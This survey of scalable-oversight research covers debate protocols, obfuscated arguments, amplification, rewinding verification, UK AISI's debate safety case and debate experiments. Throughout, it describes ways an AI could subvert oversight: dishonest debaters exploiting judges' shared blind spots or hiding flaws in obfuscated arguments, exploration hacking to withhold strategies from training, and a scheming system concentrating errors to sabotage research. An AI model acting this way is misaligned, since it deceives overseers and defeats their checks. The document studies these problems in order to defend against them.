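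Suppose the forty-hour check of a traffic report consists of 400 six-minute judgments, combined by agreed rules. Alice writes down the answer she expects the economist to give for each. Bob disputes one of these answers, and the economist spends six minutes making that judgment herself. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the economist reaches the same verdict as she would after forty hours. In the earlier example, forty-hour verdicts were right 95% of the time, and twenty-minute verdicts only 60%.

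In classical theory, a single untrusted party can also convince a judge of any PSPACE result. But the central theorems fail when the computation consults a black box, which gives answers without showing how it reached them. Human judgment is such a black box. Adding a second debater avoids this problem, because the judge can rely on the opponent to find the error.

The theorem also covers tasks in which Alice must first devise the answer, such as drawing up a research plan. She must have an argument for her answer that people could verify by checking every step, even if nobody ever does.

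People often disagree, so the paper also gives a version of debate in which the oracle's answers are random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes one because of a flaw in its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob challenges that figure, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

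This version works only if small errors in these percentages do not add up to a large error in the result. The paper calls a computation K-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by some amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most K times that amount. An average of many people's answers easily meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses it.

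The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. With K = 1, the judge has to estimate to within a fraction of a percentage point what share of people agree, and the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to settle one dispute, though a tighter proof might reduce that number. Under this protocol, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that rate.

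### Arguments too large to write out

An honest debater in doubly-efficient debate still has to carry out the whole computation, which can be impossible when an argument branches. If a claim rests on 99 sub-claims, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob could try to follow only the branch with the error, but Alice may have produced an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw he cannot feasibly find.

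*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and marks each as true or false. Bob then either picks a sub-claim at random for her to defend in the same way, or objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on it support it. Suppose she says 66 out of 99 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding a false one. If she had said 50 out of 99, a single false entry could have changed the conclusion, and his chance might have been only 2%. Bob can object to an argument this fragile, and Alice then loses. Li and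 colleagues consider this reasonable, since an argument built on fuzzy human judgments should not fail when one of them is wrong.

They measure sensitivity by the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the sub-claims' weights. If Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the conclusion had required all 99 sub-claims to be true, ρ would have been 99.

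After d levels, a person judges the one claim that remains. If Alice's original answer was false, the person has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching it. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions catch a false answer 99% of the time. People then make about 300 judgments instead of 970,299. The saving depends heavily on depth, since ρᵈ is already over a million at ten levels.

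The protocol handles the same kinds of problem as prover-estimator debate, an earlier answer to obfuscated arguments, but gives stronger guarantees. It works for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this to make training less stable.

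Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. If every step of an argument has sensitivity ρ and the claims at the bottom are all different, Bob and the judge together need at least 0.98 · ρᵈ oracle calls to be right 99% of the time. For the three-level example that is 63 calls, about a fifth of what the protocol uses. They call the protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each particular argument, not just to the hardest ones.

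### Questioning one model from a saved state

All these debates need one debater who argues for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such debater. The method uses a single untrusted model, the prover, and relies on the verifier's control of the computer the prover runs on.

The prover carries out the computation and commits to a complete record of it, including every answer it attributes to the oracle. The verifier reads only a few entries. The verifier also saves the prover's state when the record is complete and restores that state before every question, so a dishonest prover cannot adapt its replies to the questions it has already received.

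The verifier also has to catch false oracle answers without checking all of them. The method therefore requires a robust computation, one whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To support a false output, the prover has to falsify more than that fraction. With ε = 0.31, the chance that 77 randomly chosen answers are then all correct is less than one in a trillion. An error-correcting code spreads any mistake in the rest of the record over many positions, so reading a few of them is enough to find it.

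Guan and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that sees six pixels of an image and guesses the digit, correctly 59.4% of the time. The computation asked for its guess on many random sets of six pixels and reported whether a majority voted for a given digit. These are median results for up to 50 images, with times as multiples of the time for running the computation directly:

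| Oracle answers in the computation | Oracle calls by the verifier | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| About 1 million | 76 | 4.0 | 65 |
| About 17 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| About 67 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The verifier's oracle calls hardly increase as the computation grows from 256 answers to 67 million. The verifier runs faster than the direct computation only above roughly seven million answers. The prover takes about 60 times as long as the direct computation at the larger sizes, so the scheme as a whole uses much more computing than it saves. But the direct computation was unusually fast here because it looked up each oracle answer in a table. If every answer took real effort, the reduction from 67 million calls to 80 would matter much more to the verifier than these running times.

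But in this test the verifier did not need the prover. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, the verifier could estimate the majority without the prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels as it queries in the protocol. With ε at 0.31, at least 81% of the votes go to the correct digit, and the majority in a random sample of 80 votes would be wrong less than once in 100 million times. The verifier would therefore be almost perfectly accurate on its own with the same number of oracle calls, which makes the scheme redundant in the sense of the objection. The robustness that lets the protocol work with few queries also makes the answer easy to estimate by sampling.

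Guan and colleagues say that the protocol is needed for computations that process the oracle's answers further or use earlier answers to choose later questions. Their test, which did neither, confirms that the protocol runs with the stated resources. Testing whether it adds value would require a computation whose result the verifier could not estimate by sampling.

### What the proofs assume

The savings in these theorems depend on several conditions, which vary between protocols:

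- **An honest side.** In every debate protocol, one debater argues for the correct answer and plays well enough to win. Rewinding does not need this, but the model must have no outside memory that survives a rewind.
- **Enough computation.** The 2018 theorem and the bounds on reading give the debaters unlimited computation. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater has to be able to carry out the whole computation. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice has to know the correct answer to every sub-claim she states.
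- **Agreed rules.** Everyone knows in advance how the steps combine into a conclusion, and the conclusion is correct if all the steps are.
- **Checkable steps.** The argument consists of pieces that a person or a simple program could check one at a time.
- **Reliable small judgments.** The human-judgment oracle sets the standard of correctness for small questions, and the debaters can predict its answers accurately.
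- **Robustness.** With random human answers, with sampled sub-claims and with rewinding, small errors in individual judgments must not reverse the result.
- **Successful training.** The theorems prove that winning honest strategies exist, and training has to find them.

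## What decomposition and debate still require of judges and honest debaters

The proofs about debate assume that somebody can divide an argument into pieces, that people judge those pieces correctly, and that an honest debater can find a flawed piece. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling also break up hard judgments and make similar assumptions. Whether these schemes extend oversight or only move the problem of oversight elsewhere depends on how hard the assumptions are to check.

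### Splitting a question and training on the result

Iterated amplification repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question that is too large to answer within the budget and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of an AI assistant answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains a new assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the new assistant replaces the old one.

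Suppose that checking a long traffic report takes an economist 1,000 judgments of six minutes each, or 100 hours. The first assistant has only learned to imitate her six-minute judgments. By asking it ten questions, she can settle a question that takes ten judgments. The second assistant learns to do this alone, so asking it ten questions covers 100 judgments, and a third round covers all 1,000. She never handles more than ten answers at a time. If each round needs 500 examples at twenty minutes each, the three rounds take 500 hours of her time, as much as checking five reports unaided. After that, the assistant can check any number of reports.

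Recursive reward modeling applies the same idea to ratings. The developer first uses reward modeling to train assistants on tasks that people can rate, such as checking citations or rerunning a traffic count. Economists then use these assistants to rate whole reports, and a new reward model learns from the aided ratings. A generator trained against that model may help people rate something harder. Unlike the new assistant in amplification, which imitates an answer that a person put together, the generator can find answers that nobody could have put together, as long as people with assistants can recognize a good one.

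The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* expresses a hope, common to much of this work, that any answer people rely on will trace back to a setting in which a human fully understood why it was correct. In amplification, the economist understands her ten answers and how they fit together, but she does not see the 1,000 judgments underneath, so she has to trust that each earlier round went well.

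### Small errors in many parts

If each of the 1,000 judgments has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. In amplification, if a combined answer is right only when all ten of its parts are, the share of wrong answers rises from 1% to about 10% after one round, 63% after two and over 99.99% after three.

Repetition could prevent this. If the assistants answer every smaller question three times and the majority answer counts, the final answer is wrong in only about two cases per million. The assistants then make 27,000 small judgments instead of 1,000, which requires only more computation. But this calculation assumes that the three attempts go wrong independently. Copies of one assistant will often make the same mistake, and then repetition helps little. As in debate, errors also matter less when the conclusion can still be right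 despite some of them.

The split can be wrong even if every piece is right. The economist might ask about traffic, revenue and air quality but forget to ask who pays. Or a report might define rush hour as two hours when it estimates revenue and as four when it estimates congestion. Someone who sees only one piece can't notice either mistake. A person who can recognize a complete and consistent split may already know a good deal about how to judge the report.

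Some evidence suggests that isolated pieces of an argument are hard to judge. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) discusses experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### A debater can choose which judgment to exploit

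Errors do not accumulate in this way in a debate with cross-examination, because the judge rules on a single disputed step. But the debaters choose that step.

Suppose the economist makes 400 small judgments in the forty-hour check of a traffic report and gets 1% of them wrong. If her mistakes are random slips, neither debater can predict them, so she judges the disputed step correctly 99% of the time. A majority of three such economists would be wrong only 0.03% of the time.

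The economist's mistakes may instead be predictable. For example, she may always overestimate how many drivers will switch to buses. If Alice is honest and writes the true answer to every step, Bob can look for a true step that the economist will reject. With 400 steps and a 1% chance of such a mistake at each, there is a 98% chance that at least one such step exists. A dishonest Alice can use the same weakness by resting a false conclusion on a step that the economist will wrongly accept, so Bob can lose even if he points to the right step.

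Alice could protect herself by writing down what the economist will say, whether or not it is true. The theorems about human-judgment oracles allow this because they define the oracle's answers as correct. The debate then gives the verdict the economist would reach by making all 400 judgments herself, including about four mistakes. That verdict may still be right if the conclusion can tolerate four errors. Otherwise, debate only reduces the work needed to reach the wrong answer.

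### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even with a perfect judge, the honest debater has to know where the opponent's argument fails. Barnes and Christiano found this to be a serious problem when people debated physics questions before judges who didn't know the answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving recalled that Barnes had quickly found and fixed several other weaknesses in the debate rules before getting stuck on obfuscated arguments.

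A slightly adapted version of one of their illustrations shows the problem. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is not prime, but nobody has made its factors public. The honest debater says that it has smaller prime factors and supports this with a quick test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

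- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor from X up to its square root.

At least one claim is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without learning something about the factors. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart in debates about physics problems, such as a ball on a string or a train on a circular track. The dishonest debater repeatedly split a false claim into parts until it was unclear which part was wrong. An honest argument could be just as long, and a single error could also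 ruin it. An experienced physicist might sense that one approach was messy and the other clean, but could not easily justify that feeling to a layperson step by step.

If a 1,000-step argument has one flaw and the honest debater picks a step at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 0.1%. The debaters could improve the odds by examining every step. But Barnes and Christiano point out that with enough computation to do this, both debaters can write out their full arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them. The redundancy objection thus applies to debate itself, because this simpler method may be enough when the flaw is feasible to find, and debate may fail otherwise.

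If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the protocol allows cross-examination, debate can settle any question in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random choices and make occasional errors. Debate can still save the judge a great deal of reading under this limit, but the judge can no longer trust arguments too large for the debaters to work through.

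Amplification has a similar problem. Suppose the person splits the question of whether RSA-2048 is prime into the same two claims. The assistant can't settle either one. If it guesses that both are true, the person combines the answers correctly but reaches the false conclusion that the number is prime. According to Barnes, nobody can always tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of questions.

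### Betting on the pieces

Prover-estimator debate (2025) is meant to remove the dishonest side's advantage. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as a protocol in which Alice, the prover, supports her answer with subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

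Suppose Alice's conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can answer this obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. He gives each subclaim a probability of 99%. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is only 37%, so Alice has not established her conclusion. To rebut this, she would have to show that his estimate for a particular subclaim is wrong, but she has no better estimate herself.

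Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true and Alice knows it. Bob can again say 99% for each and defeat the conclusion, although he is off by only one percentage point on any subclaim she might challenge. A debate over such a small difference may not settle who is right. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. If the conclusion needed only 60 of the 100 subclaims, Bob would have to set many of his probabilities far too low to defeat it, and Alice could challenge one of those.

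The protocol returns no answer on an unstable question. UK AISI notes that this keeps the protocol safe but makes it useful only for stable questions. UK AISI does not yet know how to show that the questions developers care about are stable. Li and colleagues' later protocol has a similar limit, because Bob can reject an argument that depends too much on a few pieces.

Experts also know some things that they can't support with an argument suitable for debate. A doctor who has seen thousands of scans may recognize a disease but be unable to give steps that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down a checkable argument for that confidence. Debate is poorly suited to such knowledge, even with honest models and careful judges.

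Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist before he cofounded the research organization Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution and that no oversight method now in use definitely works at scale. He also said that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours. Short debates between such models are little evidence of whether a debater could win a longer one through obfuscation.

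### Judges who share a mistake

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align such an AI, and Irving signaled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's objection to debate draws on a fable in which mice plan to hang a bell on a cat but have no way to get it around the cat's neck. In what he calls a cat-belling problem, one step contains the difficulty, and the rest of the plan is useless until someone solves that step. He compares debate to a spaceship drive that supposedly produces thrust without pushing anything backward. Every known physical interaction conserves momentum, so a machine built from such interactions must too, however complicated it is. Anyone who claims that the drive works should be able to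 identify the part that doesn't conserve momentum.

Debate has a similar difficulty, because human judges accept some bad arguments and different judges tend to accept the same ones. Yudkowsky asked Irving to imagine judges who flip coins, which would clearly not work. He then asked what property real judges need that coin flips lack, if not unbiased errors. According to Yudkowsky, Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him.

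Part of the answer is that judges must do better than chance, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's argument said as much: their verdicts have to correlate with the truth. But average accuracy is not enough. In each of the last three rows of this table, a single judge is right 60% of the time:

| How the judges err | One judge | Majority of 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| They flip coins | 50% | 50% |
| Each is right 60% of the time on every question, independently | 60% | 98% |
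| Each is right 65% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 15% on the rest, independently | 60% | 90% |
| All share one misconception on 40% of questions and are right on the others | 60% | 60% |

In the third row, more judges would not raise accuracy above 90%, because on one question in ten the majority is nearly always wrong. If AI systems can choose which questions decide a debate, they may learn to choose the ones the majority gets wrong.

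AI judges share errors too. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from four companies and found that all were biased by style, mostly in favor of markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Three of them also preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A panel of these models could cancel out some of the length bias but would keep much of the formatting bias. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This would help if eight near-copies outvoted two independent judges who were right, but it can't correct a mistake that all ten make.

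Yudkowsky also cites an essay contest on when human-level AI would arrive, held by a foundation that funds work on AI risk and whose median estimate was then 2050. He says the prizes went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk, although he had already written an essay explaining why 2050 was wrong. Commenters replied that the estimate was a median with wide uncertainty, so it gave substantial probability to earlier dates. They also quoted his essay's prediction that scaled-up versions of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The case suggests that thoughtful judges can lean the same way, but it is weak evidence about debate because nobody cross-examined the essays.

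### Three replies to the objection

One commenter replied that every way of solving alignment needs good judges, because human researchers will also disagree about which plan is safe and somebody will have to choose. This is a fair point about debate's added value, since a blind spot that an economist has with or without debate does not count against debate in particular. But training debaters to win rewards them for finding and using that blind spot, which a human colleague might only stumble on. Debate could then make the economist less accurate than she would be alone.

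Another reply questions the comparison with physics. A commenter pointed out that in a 14-step proof of a known theorem, every step may be elementary, so it makes no sense to ask which one overcomes the difficulty. But anyone who claims to have proved that P differs from NP should be able to explain how the proof gets around relativization, a barrier known to defeat many proof methods. Yudkowsky's demand is fair only if judging has a barrier like relativization.

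If judges would respond to every question the same way whether a claim was true or false, no procedure based only on their responses could determine which it was. Yudkowsky's example is the length of the Emperor of China's nose, which nobody can learn by polling people who have never seen him. This limit is weaker than his argument needs, because debate does not keep asking the same question. Someone who firmly believes that there are 82,026 primes below 2²⁰ can still add two numbers correctly, which is all the prime-counting debate requires in most rounds. Another commenter similarly argued that debate relies on informative responses in particular parts of the argument.

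This suggests a better answer to Yudkowsky's question: the judges can be biased about the whole claim, as long as every false conclusion has some line of questioning that leads to a piece they judge correctly, and the honest debater can find it. True conclusions must also survive any line of questioning that a dishonest debater can find. Arithmetic has this property and coin flips don't, but whether arguments about traffic policy or AI safety have it is an empirical question. Yudkowsky doubts that such a way of breaking up debates exists for human judges, and nobody has shown that it does for questions like these.

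A method mentioned in the third reply can sometimes recover the truth when most judges are wrong. In the "surprisingly popular" algorithm, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the algorithm picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't. If 65 say yes and predict that 70% will say yes, while 35 say no but predict that 80% will say yes, the average prediction for "yes" is 73.5%. Only 65% say yes, so the algorithm picks "no".

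The method works here because a minority knows both the right answer and the common mistake. It can correct a mistaken majority in this way, but not a misconception that everyone shares. If all 100 people believed that Philadelphia was the capital and expected everyone to agree, their answers would match their predictions, and the algorithm could not detect the error. It would also fail if a debater persuaded the informed minority of the wrong answer.

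Irving's own work treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving consider how to strengthen a protocol against it, and one of their headings states the condition "Not too many errors in unknown places". UK AISI suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. The other debater would then have to find an argument that avoids those claims. But a dishonest debater could also block the step that would expose a lie, so blocking would probably have to be limited. Limited blocking can help only if there are also few exploitable errors.

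### What a debate safety case takes on trust

UK AISI's 2025 safety case sets out many of these conditions for one use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. In this one, an AI company uses a system trained by debate for research tasks that would each take a person five to fifteen days. One copy advises the staff and can't run code. The other works in a data center with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data center, which erases everything else the copy produced there.

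The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time, written ε.
3. The error rate stays that low during use, because debates and training continue.
4. Errors at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

A model could undermine the first claim by exploration hacking, or deliberately not trying a strategy that training would reward. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning it. UK AISI does not know how to rule this out. One proposed test is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's score barely drops, that is evidence that Bob had not been missing any good replies. The test does not require knowing the correct answers, but exploration hacking could also undermine the further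 training.

The second claim raises the problems of pieces, flaws and judges. UK AISI imagines using an enormous amount of computation to expand every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges rule on each branch. The safety case has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true. Matching the process requires stability and protection from obfuscated arguments. For the answers to be mostly true, people must make few systematic errors, and the models that simulate them must copy their judgments accurately. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

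The fourth claim reduces how much the other claims need to establish. Suppose each run involves 1,000 actions, the average error rate ε is 0.1%, and sabotaging the research would take ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. But a scheming system could concentrate its errors in the same run. Over 100 runs, the same average allows 100 bad actions, enough for ten successful attacks. UK AISI therefore assumes the worst about each error and limits coordination by keeping the runs separate, resetting the data center, and continuing to train the system on its mistakes.

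UK AISI does not consider the whole argument strong with current techniques. The safety case also does not cover uses where a single mistake could be disastrous.

### Checks with a stated error rate

Zhang and colleagues ask what it would take for a person to trust one model's answer after questioning it. Unlike the human-judgment oracle, this person can make mistakes. Anyone who uses the method has to supply bounds on how often a false claim would pass each check and how often the person would carry out that check wrongly.

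Their example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and for each check the organizer picks one at random and compares it with fixed records. A schedule with one conflict fails a correctly performed check 5% of the time, so it has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 60 checks in a row. But if the organizer makes a mistake in 1% of checks, a sound schedule passes all 60 only 55% of the time. Checking each requirement once would catch the conflict 99% of the time and accept a sound schedule 82% of the time, which is better on both counts.

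Random checks are more useful when any false claim must fail a large share of them. Freivalds' method tests whether a table of numbers, C, is the matrix product of two others, A and B. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two differ at least half the time, so five checks catch the error about 97% of the time. For 100-by-100 tables, the five checks take about 150,000 steps, while ordinary multiplication takes a million. A person who performs each check correctly 99% of the time would accept a correct product about 95% of the time.

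In both examples, the structure of the task guarantees that a false claim fails a known share of the checks, whatever the model says. A traffic report has no such guarantee, because its conclusion may be wrong due to one bad assumption while everything else in it is correct. Zhang and colleagues assume the bounds and do not measure them in people. In their simulations, a second language model did the checking. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

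### Which requirements are easier to check than the answer

Some of these requirements are much easier to check than a research result or a traffic report, while others could be just as hard:

| Requirement | Possible check | Easier than checking the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Test the data center's isolation and estimate how many bad actions an attack would take | Usually, because nobody has to judge the research itself |
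| Training by debate continues during use | Inspect the training setup | Yes |
| A few wrong pieces can't reverse the conclusion | Calculate how many errors it would take | Yes, if the rule for combining the pieces is explicit |
| The split is complete and consistent | Let other people or models look for gaps | A reported gap is often easy to confirm, but a missing one may be hard to notice |
| The honest debater can find flaws | Plant flaws and count how many it finds | Only for flaws that resemble the planted ones |
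| Debaters do not hold back good arguments | Train an opponent further and see whether it finds better replies | No reliable test exists yet |
| Judges get the decisive pieces right | Compare their verdicts with known answers | Only where such answers exist |

The last row matters most for Yudkowsky's objection. UK AISI suggests comparing human judgments with the ground truth in subjects such as mathematics, and checking for known biases in other subjects. It warns that good judgment in mathematics may not carry over to those subjects, and that people may have biases nobody has noticed.

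In the traffic example, debate would extend the economists' oversight if the dispute came down to an error they could find in existing records. They might overestimate how many drivers will switch to buses, for instance, and one study of cities that already charge drivers could correct that error in every later debate. But if the dispute comes down to how people will travel in twenty years, or how to weigh a shorter journey against a poorer driver's costs, the economists can't settle it from records. The debate may have isolated the question the report depends on, but they still have to make the hard judgment.

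## Experiments that compare debate and critique with unaided judging

When researchers know the right answers, they can measure how much a debate or a critic helps a judge. Their results range from a gain of 28 percentage points to a loss of 25. Much of this variation comes from what the judges could see, how capable they were, and what the researchers compared debate with.

### What a fair test needs

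A fair test of whether a scheme improves judgment uses the same judges, or similar people assigned at random, and gives them the same information and time with and without the scheme. Suppose some economists see only a traffic report, while others also see a debate about it. If the second group does better, it might be because they had more time to read, or because the debaters quoted traffic counts that the first group never received.

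The choice of baseline also matters. The simplest baseline is direct judging, in which the judge works alone. But without a debate, people would often ask one AI model and then decide whether to believe it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this has the structure of consultancy, a baseline in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, but in open consultancy it argues for the answer it prefers.

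Suppose the model prefers the right answer on 84% of questions. A judge who always believes the consultant is then right 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy and 84% in open consultancy. If debate brings the judge to 75%, it scores 25 points above ordinary consultancy and 9 points below open consultancy. But a judge who believes everything has no protection against a wrong or dishonest model, so a good test also reports how often the judge catches the consultant's wrong answers.

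### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to run such tests, called sandwiching because the AI model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed it a year later. The non-experts use a scheme to supervise the model, and researchers check their verdicts against those of experts or an answer key. For example, journalists could judge traffic reports with the help of a critic, and researchers could compare the journalists' verdicts with those of economists who had a week for each report.

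Real experts are expensive, so many studies use a substitute. The "expert" is often someone who has read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the "non-expert" is a judge who has not, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

Sandwiching, like tests of weak-to-strong generalization, only works on questions that somebody can already answer. The journalists' success therefore matters mainly as evidence about whether the same scheme would help the economists with reports that they cannot judge unaided. This inference is uncertain because the journalists may only have lacked knowledge that the economists had, whereas the economists may lack knowledge that nobody has.

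Non-experts can also do well for reasons that won't last. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise believed the model. That strategy beats the model only as long as people know some answers that the model gets wrong.

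### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on science-fiction stories. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. They could quote the story, and a tool marked the quotes that matched the text. The judges saw the question, the two answers and the arguments, but not the story.

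| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | At least 89%, by the researchers' estimate |

Debate added 28 points for both kinds of judge, though the judges who worked alone did not have the evidence. A debater can supply it by quoting the decisive line, but that may not help a judge who has already read the line and misunderstood it. The result also depends on the quotes being genuine. Khan and colleagues note that a debater could otherwise make up a different story, and the judge could not tell.

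Withholding the story could also represent a judge's lack of time to read it. Judges who read a debate of at most 900 words instead of the story did less than a fifth of the reading. A fair comparison would have given unaided judges as much time to search the story as it takes to read a debate. But the baseline judges had either none of the story or all of it, so the 28-point gain may overstate debate's advantage over a quick search.

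Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made the AI judge more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The result is encouraging for debate because training would reward persuasion. The comparison was somewhat unfair to consultancy because, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A later study with a better-calibrated judge still found that debate was the only method that improved significantly as the models became more persuasive.

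### Debates where nothing is hidden

The gains mostly disappeared when judges had the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and four models as judges. On tasks with a hidden article, debate again helped all but the weakest judge, though judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On tasks in mathematics, science and logic with nothing hidden, the effect depended on the judge:

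- Gemma 7B, the weakest, did worse with a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

This fits the idea of a useful range between judges who are too weak to follow the arguments and judges who don't need them, but the range was narrow and the gains within it were small. More rounds of debate made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges had learned to answer questions but not to assess debates, and that training them to do so might help. The debaters had not been trained to debate either.

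Judges in open consultancy mostly accepted the consultant's answer, whether or not it was right. When one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Overall accuracy was often no higher than in open consultancy, and weaker judges did worse. Debate would still suit a city that is more concerned about acting on a bad traffic report than about rejecting a good one.

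### When a critic helps

A critic can help without a full debate. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that criticisms written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for code. Both kinds of critic sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but that their answers were harder to criticize.

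In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when criticism helps a judge that can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The main baseline was open consultancy, which left out the critic.

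Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1 because a judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. F1 for the verdict "incorrect" is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of rejected solutions that are wrong and R is the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this and the F1 for "correct". If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all, accuracy is 70%, but F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so macro-F1 is 0.41.

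The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
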